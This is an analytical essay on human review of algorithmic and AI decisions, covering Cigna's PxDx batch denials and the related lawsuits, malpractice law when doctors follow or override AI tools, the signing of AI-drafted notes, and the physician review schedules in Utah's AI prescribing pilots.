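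## Insurance denials: doctors who sign what an algorithm selects

In the first two months of 2022, a doctor at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, signed about 121,000 refusals to pay for tests and treatments. Software had selected the claims because it found a mismatch in each, and the doctor's signature made each refusal a medical decision. An audit partner, by comparison, signs one opinion after a team has worked for months.

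### Why a doctor has to sign

American health plans generally pay only for care that is "medically necessary". An insurer that refuses payment on this ground is overruling the doctor who ordered the care, so many states require another doctor to make that decision. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, report that regulators expect these doctors, whom insurers call medical directors, to examine the patient's records, review the insurer's coverage policy and use their own expertise.

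The rule that a doctor must sign off applies only to refusals. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that nurses at Cigna can approve payment on their own, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money but a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment.

Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna until 2022, gave examples of mistakes she found by reading files closely, which a doctor who didn't open the files couldn't have caught. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck, but the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. In another, Cigna had refused a test for a patient with a sexually transmitted disease, who turned out to have toenail fungus.

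The requirement also makes refusals expensive. Former executives told ProPublica, the nonprofit newsroom that published the investigation with The Capitol Forum, that refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars because a nurse had to screen it before a doctor reviewed it. Many common tests cost no more than that, so Cigna paid for them.

### How PxDx works

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, joined Cigna in 2010 to look for savings. His team listed common tests and procedures alongside the diagnoses Cigna thought justified each one. Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

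When a doctor bills Cigna for a listed test, the software compares the code for the test with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the software sends the claim to a medical director in a batch with others. Former employees said the medical director denied the whole batch with an electronic signature, without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

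Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these refusals for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had confirmed a deficiency, which can weaken the bones. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, though such a record would seem to require a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor apparently considered the case individually and still got it wrong, so taking longer doesn't guarantee a good decision.

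In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without review. A company presentation estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. At $200 per claim, traditional reviews would have cost $3.6 million, more than the refusals saved. Cigna added the test, a decision that made financial sense on those numbers only because the doctor's part cost almost nothing.

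### Where the 1.2 seconds comes from

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In a follow-up that May, ProPublica attributed the average to "internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast they worked". Neither article shows how the average was calculated.

The spreadsheets were probably Cigna's monthly dashboards, which gave each type of case a "handle time". Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took to decide such a case, while Day and others said it was the longest they were supposed to take. The 1.2 seconds may be the handle time for PxDx claims, although Rucker and Armstrong don't say so. If it is, it could be a target or an estimate rather than a measured time.

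The number of refusals provides a separate check on review time. January and February 2022 had about 40 working days, or 320 hours at eight hours a day. The table shows how long the three medical directors whose totals ProPublica published could have spent on each claim.

| Medical director | PxDx refusals in two months | Total time at 1.2 seconds each | Most time per claim, if they did nothing else |
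|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter | 121,000 | 40 hours | 9.5 seconds |
| A second doctor | 80,000 | 27 hours | 14 seconds |
| A third doctor | 63,000 | 21 hours | 18 seconds |

Even if the 1.2-second average is several times too low, the first doctor had less than ten seconds for each claim. By comparison, ProPublica reported testimony in a case about Aetna, another insurer, indicating that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year, which allows 12 minutes per case over a 2,000-hour working year.

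These totals come from the same dashboards, and Cigna has called the reporters' copy inaccurate without identifying any errors. Former doctors confirmed that the figures in the PxDx column counted denials.

An average also hides differences between claims. A batch of 50 at 1.2 seconds each takes one minute, and a doctor could spend 50 seconds on one odd claim and sign the other 49 in the remaining ten. So the average doesn't prove that every claim went unread. But people read about four words a second, so 1.2 seconds is enough for about five words, and most of the claims in such a batch can't have had a meaningful review.

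### Cigna's defence

Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that PxDx is simple software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. Patients have already been treated when the software processes the bill, so PxDx can't stop anyone from receiving care. A doctor in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused claim. Cigna added that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines, and that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code.

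These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6% of claims, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in those two months.

Cigna also disputes ProPublica's account of what its doctors do. In a July 2023 statement, it said that a physician reviews claims individually and that no more than 50 are sent at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors consider the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Muney had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims.

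Cigna has a reasonable argument that these claims need less scrutiny than a request for surgery, because the sums are small, the treatment is over and patients can appeal. A doctor might also settle many claims by answering one question, much as auditors can deal with 90 contracts that share a refund clause. If 50 claims are for the same test with the same unsuitable diagnosis, a minute spent on that combination might be enough, but the doctor would have to open each patient's records to know whether any of them is an exception.

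Appeals are a weak substitute for this check. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If 10% of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, and patients with wrong refusals were no more likely to appeal than others, patients would appeal 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong refusals. Resubmitted claims would correct some of the rest, but only where the patient's doctor had a better code to submit.

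Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, pointed out that about 80% of appeals succeeded when Cigna's Medicare plans refused to approve treatment in advance. PxDx refusals are a different kind, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong PxDx refusals could be far lower than 80%. The most useful number would be how often Cigna's doctors overrule the software and pay a claim it has flagged, but Cigna didn't give it in either of its public replies.

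Cigna compares PxDx with the way the government's Medicare programme rejects claims with the wrong codes. According to ProPublica, though, the government's system does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna told van Terheyden, in a letter signed by a doctor, that the test was not medically necessary. A letter stating only that the code did not match Cigna's list would have described the process more honestly.

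### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California on 24 July 2023. The case is named after Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose claim for an ultrasound Cigna had refused. Cigna produced a sworn statement that PxDx had never reviewed the claims of Kisting-Leung or two of the other five plaintiffs. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so Judge Dale Drozd ruled in March 2025 that they could not sue over PxDx.

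*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. But two other claims survived for some plaintiffs, and both depend on what counts as a doctor's decision.

The first claim is under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. The plaintiffs said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna answered that its medical directors did decide, because they used PxDx. Drozd rejected this reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that it conflicted with the plan's plain language, even if Cigna had discretion to interpret that language.

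The second claim rests on a California statute that lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that a doctor who spends an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". No court in the case has come closer to saying that a review can be too quick to count as one.

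At that stage, however, Drozd had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. He did not find that Cigna's doctors took 1.2 seconds, and he did not say how long would have been enough. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but again denied that PxDx was an algorithm.

By August 2026 only two plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had begun questioning its staff under oath. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) asked Drozd to let the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October, with the last written reply due in March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027. A similar case, Snyder v. Cigna, is under way in Connecticut, and lawyers in the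 two cases are sharing witnesses. If either case goes to trial, the evidence could establish what the doctors saw on their screens and how long they looked at it.

### Robo-signing

Mortgage companies had a similar scandal in 2010. In many American states, a lender has to go to court to repossess a home, and it usually files an affidavit, a sworn statement about the loan and what the borrower owes. Homeowners' lawyers discovered that employees were signing thousands of these without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month. In a normal working month, that is roughly a minute per document, about 50 times Cigna's reported average.

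Stephan stated in the affidavits that he had personal knowledge of the facts, but he had relied on figures from colleagues and often had not read the whole document. Many of the borrowers were behind on their payments, and many of the claims that PxDx flagged may likewise not have been payable. The affidavits were still false, because they described a check that Stephan had not done.

Stephan's sworn statements made the wrongdoing easier to prove than it is at Cigna, because once he admitted not having checked the records, a court could compare that admission with what he had sworn. A denial letter with a doctor's name on it implies that the doctor considered the claim, but it might not state what the doctor read. A rule could require insurers to include that in the letter, and a doctor who had opened no records would then have to say so or lie.

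The companies paid nearly all of the money. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, mostly as help for borrowers. Few individuals faced serious penalties. The main exception was Lorraine Brown, who ran a document-processing company called DocX and went to prison over a scheme in which staff forged signatures on mortgage documents. Employees who signed their own names without reading mostly went unpunished.

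### What newer laws require of the doctor

States have since written more specific rules. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from refusing care on grounds of medical necessity. In 2025, Arizona passed a law on the medical director's role in refusals, which took effect in July 2026, and Texas restricted automated decisions. The table shows how each of these laws, and the older California rule, would apply to the signing that ProPublica described.

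| Law | What it requires | Would the reported signing break it? |
|---|---|---|
| California, older rule | A competent licensed professional makes the refusal | Probably, on Drozd's reading |
| California, SB 1120 | The professional reviews the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history where applicable and individual circumstances | Yes, if the doctor saw only codes |
| Arizona | The medical director reviews each refusal individually, uses independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on someone else's recommendation | Yes |
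| Texas | An automated decision system does not make a refusal, even in part | Probably, unless PxDx only sorts claims for a doctor to decide |

SB 1120 improves on the older rule in two ways. It covers any "software tool", so Cigna would gain little by arguing that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm. It also lists what the doctor has to consider, so an investigator knows what to check. If the computer's log shows that a doctor never opened the patient's history in a case where it mattered, the insurer would have trouble showing that the doctor followed the law, regardless of what is in the denial letter.

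Arizona's wording is the hardest to reconcile with signing denials in batches, because a doctor who signs 50 with one click has not reviewed them individually, even if they thought about the batch for an hour. But the requirement of independent judgement is difficult to enforce once the doctor opens each claim separately. An investigator would struggle to prove that a doctor who looked at one screen for 15 seconds, agreed with the software and clicked had not exercised any judgement.

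Older, less specific laws can also apply to this conduct. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate a case. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply.

None of the laws in the table sets a minimum time for a decision, limits how many decisions a doctor may make in a day, or requires an insurer to report how often its doctors agree with the software. California's act requires insurers to review their tools periodically and open them to state inspection, but these checks on the tools could show that PxDx matches codes correctly without revealing whether doctors look at the claims.

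A minimum review time would be easy to evade, since a doctor could leave a claim open while doing something else. It would also waste time on the simplest cases. Caseload is more useful as a warning sign. A regulator could ask every insurer how many refusals each doctor signed and investigate anyone whose total left less than, say, two minutes per case. It could then have independent doctors reassess 200 of those refusals from the full records. If they would have paid 30 of them and the original doctor had overruled the software in none, the original doctor's review was adding very little.

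State laws also leave out many patients. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. ERISA generally keeps states from regulating those plans as insurance, and the US Department of Labor oversees them instead. For these patients, Drozd's ruling on the plan's promise of a medical director may matter more than the new state laws, though an employer could rewrite that promise.

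### What happens to the doctors

By May 2023 a congressional committee, several state regulators and two organisations that accredit health insurers were looking into PxDx, and the Labor Department was still examining such practices in 2024. All of them directed their inquiries at the company. The committee did ask how many claims each medical director had refused, but no regulator or licensing board appears to have published a penalty against any of these doctors. The plaintiffs in Kisting-Leung sued only Cigna companies. Patients can sue their own doctors for negligence, but an insurer's medical director has usually never met the patient.

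The doctors had more to fear from their employer. Cigna's dashboards listed a score for each medical director. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that multiplying the number of cases of each type by the handle time for that type, then dividing the total by the hours worked, exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors listed. Cigna said the formula might be inaccurate and denied that the figure was a productivity score.

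In late 2020 Cigna told Day to raise this score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. The dashboards from early 2022 allowed four minutes for each request for approval before treatment. If the formula is right, a doctor who spent all their working time on these requests would need to finish each in about 5.7 minutes to score 70%. A doctor who took eight minutes each would score 50%, even if every decision was correct. Day asked managers how they measured quality and how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and said nobody would tell her.

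Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp refusals, their pay does not depend on handle times, and the improvement plan was meant to help Day meet "the most basic standards". But Day's manager had written in 2019 that case volume was one factor in raises and bonuses. Day is the only medical director in ProPublica's reporting whom Cigna threatened to fire over reviews, and its complaint was that she took too long.

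## Clinical negligence when a doctor follows, overrides or signs AI output

When a patient sues a doctor for negligence, the court has to decide what a competent doctor would have done, using rules that judges developed long before doctors could consult AI.

### Bolam and Bolitho

In the 1950s a patient named Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy at Friern Hospital in London. The staff gave him no muscle relaxant and did not restrain his body, and he flailed so violently that he suffered serious fractures. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. Bolam lost at trial in 1957, where the judge explained that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors would have acted differently.

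Forty years later, the House of Lords' *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited this protection. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup and twice had serious trouble breathing. The senior registrar did not come either time. His breathing then failed, his heart stopped and he suffered catastrophic brain damage. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway beforehand. The Lords held that a doctor with expert support can still be liable if the judge is not satisfied that the supporting opinion is "reasonable or responsible" (extract in isurv, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). But they expected judges to reject experts' views very rarely, and Patrick's family also lost their case.

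English medical law therefore starts from custom, which the Missouri court in the Hyatt case called irrelevant for engineers. Suppose a doctor follows an AI tool's advice, the patient is harmed, and three respected consultants testify that they would have followed it too. Under Bolam, that testimony would usually be enough to defend the doctor. Under Bolitho, the judge can also ask why the consultants trust the tool. Evidence that the hospital tested it on 2,000 similar patients, and that it was right more often than the consultants were, is a much better answer than "everyone in the department uses it". This kind of system check can help to defend a doctor who did not redo the tool's work.

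Custom is less helpful when a tool is new, because there may be no body of doctors with an established way of using it. A bad habit can also become custom. If most doctors came to sign AI summaries after a quick skim, the Bolam test would protect a doctor who did the same until a court found the practice illogical.

Since 2015 the Bolam test has not governed what doctors must tell patients about the risks of treatment and the reasonable alternatives. If a hospital's tool recommends surgery and the doctor prefers drugs, the patient could argue that the doctor should have mentioned both.

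American law also began by measuring doctors against customary practice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) describe the traditional rule as requiring the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have, and add that some states now use the standard of what a reasonable physician would do. If an American case goes to trial, a jury usually decides it after hearing experts from both sides, whereas in England a judge decides without a jury.

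### Who is exposed when the tool is right or wrong

| | Doctor follows the tool | Doctor overrides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Little exposure, unless the doctor carries out the treatment badly | High exposure if the patient is harmed, because the file contains a correct warning |
| **Tool is wrong** | Some exposure, depending on whether a competent doctor would have noticed. The patient may also sue the hospital or the tool's maker | Little exposure, because the doctor has prevented the harm |

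Negligence claims require harm, so most will come from following bad AI advice or overriding good AI advice. But a doctor who overrode a correct warning is not automatically negligent, because the court has to judge the decision on what the doctor knew at the time.

That can be hard for a jury to do. Suppose a tool flags 50 of 1,000 brain scans, and 10 of the 50 show real bleeding. A radiologist correctly dismisses the 40 false alarms but also dismisses one real bleed. None of those 40 patients will sue, so the jury will hear about the patient whose bleed the tool flagged and the radiologist missed.

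### Mock jurors and the chemotherapy dose

Legal scholars had warned that American juries might punish doctors for taking unorthodox advice from a computer. In March 2020 Tobia and colleagues tested this on a representative sample of American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI tool to recommend drug doses. The tool advised either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

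Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and doctors at four German academic hospitals (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table gives average ratings for three of the groups.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German doctors, 2023–24 (248) |
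|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the tool advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the tool advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose against the tool's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the tool's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German doctors' second rating, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

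In 2020, following the tool raised the rating by 1.22 points, whether or not the dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68, so participants cared more about whether the doctor had followed the tool than about whether the treatment was customary. The pattern among Americans was the same in 2023, but following the tool raised the rating by only 0.42 points and giving the standard dose by 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly call this a replication, but the effect of following the tool was about a third of its original size, which gives doctors much less reason to follow a tool for their own protection.

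The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions are often decisive. The doctors were more lenient than the public and rated the two doses almost equally when the tool had advised them. English judges also depend heavily on what doctors consider acceptable, so this group may be a better guide to an English case than the American jurors. Even the lowest-rated decision scored 5.31, which suggests that a doctor who overrode the tool could find a respectable expert to defend that decision.

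Participants in both studies read a short story and heard no expert witnesses. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions, although the results held with everyone included. Both papers also point out that the ratings measure blame only after harm has happened. A doctor deciding what to do should also consider how likely harm is. Suppose following the tool would harm 20% of patients like this one, and 30% of those harmed would win a claim. Overriding it would harm 5%, of whom 60% would win. The doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit would be 6% for following and 3% for overriding, so even a doctor who cared only about avoiding a lost lawsuit should override if confident in those figures.

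### Missing what the tool found

Radiologists have a more specific worry, because an AI tool often flags a scan that they then misread. A study of more than 1,300 participants, led by Michael Bernstein and published in June 2025, found that people blame a radiologist more for missing an abnormality when AI had detected it. Bernstein thinks this could leave the radiologist worse off than missing it without AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). A hospital that buys a good tool may therefore increase its radiologists' risk of being found liable on scans where they disagree with it, even if they miss fewer abnormalities overall.

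Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, in the team's earlier work, mock jurors were less inclined to blame the radiologist when they knew the AI tool's error rates. This makes sense because dismissing an alert is more reasonable when the tool is usually wrong. The finding also gives hospitals a practical reason to measure how often their tools raise false alarms before anyone sues.

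In a follow-up study published in March 2026, the same researchers tested whether the order of a radiologist's work affected how people judged a missed diagnosis. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI tool correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist missed the bleeding, and the patient received a drug that made it disastrous. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, they read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The difference is large, but with samples this size the true difference could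 be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

The experiment changed both the order and the number of readings, so the jurors may have been responding to the independent first opinion or just to the extra effort. Both radiologists missed the same bleed, so the patient was no better off in either version. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading mainly for its effect on juries.

Reading a scan before seeing the AI output is useful because it preserves an opinion that the tool has not influenced. It need not add much time either. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans a day and a second look takes two minutes. Rechecking every scan would take two hours, but rechecking only the six where the tool disagreed would take 12 minutes.

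Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, sees a strong incentive to agree with the tool: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Agreeing for this reason exposes patients to unnecessary scans and anxiety. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, 21 of 65 respondents worried about their legal position when they overrode the tool. Only four said they tended to look less carefully when it marked a scan as negative, but self-reports like these are weak evidence about behaviour. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, timings showed that radiologists spent less time on breast-screening scans the AI had tagged as normal. That may be sensible, provided the tag is reliable.

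### Signing a note that AI wrote

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. The doctor is responsible for the signed note, just as a lawyer is responsible for a brief that a junior drafted. Other doctors will rely on the note, and in a negligence claim it is often the main evidence of what happened during the consultation.

Suppose a patient tells a doctor that their chest pain stopped two weeks ago and that their father died suddenly at 45. The doctor examines only the patient's abdomen. The draft note says the pain started, rather than stopped, two weeks ago, reports a normal heart and lung examination that the doctor never did, and leaves out the father's death.

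If the doctor reads the note straight away, they will probably notice the false record of an examination, because they know they did not do one. They may well catch the error about the pain too. The omission of the father is easier to miss, since nothing in the text would remind the doctor of him. A note of 250 words takes about a minute to read, so by Hand's reasoning, failing to read it would be hard to excuse.

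A doctor who leaves 20 notes until the evening may not remember which patient's pain had stopped, and can judge only whether each note sounds plausible. Checking the notes against 20 ten-minute recordings would take three hours and 20 minutes. It is more realistic to sign each note before the next patient comes in, and to replay the recording only when the doctor is unsure of a detail that could hurt someone, such as a dose or an allergy. The practice could also compare a few complete notes with their recordings each month to learn what its AI scribe tends to leave out.

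The invented examination could also harm the doctor. If the patient has a heart attack and sues, the doctor will have to admit to signing the note without reading it or appear to have lied about the examination. Jeffrey Stephan's mortgage affidavits put him in much the same position.

### Utah's timetable for reviewing prescriptions

Most regimes leave the amount of review to the named person's judgement. In October 2026 Utah instead approved a schedule for how closely doctors must check an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. The system belongs to the start-up Nolla Health, whose customers answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. It can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne.

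ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the stages as the company describes them.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at least four weeks) | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 (at least eight weeks) | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
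| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician |

Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in stage 2 and a weekly sample in stage 3. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser refers to the "next" 500 or so patients, which would mean full review ends at about the 600th patient instead of the 500th.

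To move to the next stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Meeting these targets is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription, the system can meet the agreement target with five disagreements. A system that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time in the long run has about an 18% chance of meeting it. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%, which is a good reason to keep reviewing every case into stage 2.

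Stage 3 depends on sampling. If a share p of prescriptions is wrong and a physician reviews n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong prescription is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The next table assumes that the physician recognises every error.

| Prescriptions in a month | Reviewed at 10% | Chance of finding one if 0.1% are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
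| 500 | 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |

Sampling at this rate usually reveals common faults but often misses rare ones, and a fixed percentage works worst when the system has few patients. Reviewing at least 300 cases a month, or every case if there are fewer, would give about a 95% chance of noticing a 1% error rate at any volume above 300. At that error rate, reviewing 300 of 3,000 prescriptions would find on average only three of the 30 wrong ones, so the sample protects future patients much more than current ones. Sampling weekly instead of monthly would expose a faulty update sooner, as daily checks do for insurance claims.

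Besides random sampling, the plan includes weekly check-ins for Nolla's patients and a review of every side effect, which should expose harmful mistakes faster than a random 10% sample would. But a physician who sees only the photographs and the questionnaire can't find a fact that the app never collected. If the app didn't ask about another skin condition, all the reviewers could approve the same mistake.

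### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in the pilot is issued under the licence of an overseeing physician, who is the prescriber of record. Patients keep their usual right to sue for malpractice, and companies must be insured or able to cover the claims themselves. The Office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service.

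In stage 3, a patient could sue a doctor who had never seen their case. As with a bank manager who only observes an automated system, a court would probably look at whether the treatment rules were sound and what the doctor did when samples or complaints showed a problem. Utah's approval might help the defence, although the state insists that its agreements do not protect against liability. Utah has at least published that most later prescriptions will have no individual review, whereas a patient who received one of Cigna's letters could not know how long the doctor had spent on it.

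Acne is a reasonable place to try this. Utah says that the greater the harm from a wrong answer, and the harder it is to undo, the less willing it is to test the tool. If a cream irritates someone's skin, they can usually end the harm by no longer using it.

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, was more controversial. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

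The state kept the pilot going, but its published answers say that Doctronic must now fill 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before moving past full review, where previously it needed only 250 in total. The change is useful because the original 250, if spread evenly over ten groups, would have given each group only 25 reviews, and 25 reviews without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to 11%. With 250 error-free reviews, the limit is about 1.2%. After the full-review stage, physicians check a random sample of roughly 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

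How federal law applies to either pilot remains unclear, and a state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal review, and whether an AI tool may issue a first prescription.

### When the reviewer is less accurate than the tool

Utah's schedule relies on physicians knowing the right answer, which is reasonable for mild acne but not for every kind of medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compared Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and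 47%.

Suppose a generalist reviews the system's answers to 100 of the very hard cases, of which 83 are right and 17 wrong. If the doctor replaces every answer they disagree with, accuracy falls to the doctor's own 36%. If the doctor changes nothing, it stays at 83%. The doctor improves on that only by correcting more mistakes than they introduce. A doctor who corrects 6 of the 17 wrong answers but overturns 10 of the 83 right ones lowers the total to 79. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones by about five to one, the doctor must be about five times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to overturn a given right one to break even.

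This arithmetic supports deferring to the tool by default. A doctor with no specific reason to think the tool is wrong should accept its answer, because on average a disagreement is more likely to be the doctor's mistake. The mock-juror results also support deferring, and the law may too. Tobia and colleagues expect the legal incentive to accept AI advice to grow as its use becomes common. In England, a group of doctors who ignored a tool with a far better record than their own might struggle to give the logical reason required under Bolitho.

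The opposing argument is that a doctor who always defers adds only a signature. If a tool begins to fail on an unusual group of patients, nobody will notice unless someone forms a separate opinion. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes a way to use such opinions, in which an AI system and a person read retinal photographs separately and disagreements go to arbitration. In selected settings, this performed about as well as two human readers, with much less human work.

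Double reading suits tasks where the person and the tool are similarly accurate. On Microsoft's hardest cases, the physicians and the system could agree on at most 53 in 100, assuming their wrong answers matched wherever possible. At least 47 would go to an arbitrator, who would need to be more accurate than the system to be of much use.

For difficult diagnoses, it therefore seems right for doctors to defer to the tool by default when somebody has tested it on similar patients. The doctor can still write down a provisional diagnosis before looking at the tool's answer, as the radiologist did in the double-reading experiment, and then drop it if the tool disagrees, unless there is a concrete reason to keep it. The best reasons concern information the tool lacked. A doctor may know that the medication list is out of date, or that the patient was too embarrassed to answer a question honestly.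 Even a doctor who is less accurate than the tool can check those facts well, because doing so takes much less diagnostic skill than solving the case again.

A hospital should then judge both the tool and the doctor's overrides by what happened to the patients, though this can be slow. In the breast-screening programme, radiologists rejected some of the AI's warnings, and the researchers need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether those rejections spared women needless tests or missed cancers. Agreement with doctors, the measure Utah uses for acne, would still be misleading here. A system that can agree with its reviewers at most 53% of the time would never reach the 95% target, even though it is right more than twice as often as they are.

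## Whether personal liability makes people check

The usual argument for holding one person liable is that it makes that person careful. How well this works depends partly on whether there is money to pay for the time careful review takes, and partly on whether a reviewer worried about liability can find the error.

### What a check is worth to the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer cares only about avoiding a penalty. Checking an item then pays when

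B < e × c × t × F

B is the burden of the check, as in the Hand formula. The error rate is e, and the chance that the check catches an error is c. The chance that someone traces an uncaught error to the reviewer and punishes them is t, and the punishment costs them F in fines and lost earnings.

Suppose 2% of a tool's memos contain a serious error, a check catches 80% of these errors, 5% of uncaught errors lead to a penalty, and the penalty costs the reviewer £50,000. Checking one memo saves the reviewer £40 in penalties on average. If the check takes £100 worth of their time, they will skip it.

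The people who rely on the memo would want the reviewer to do the check. If an error does £20,000 of harm on average, the £100 check prevents an expected £320 of harm. Skipping it would be negligent under the Hand formula, but the reviewer would still be £60 better off.

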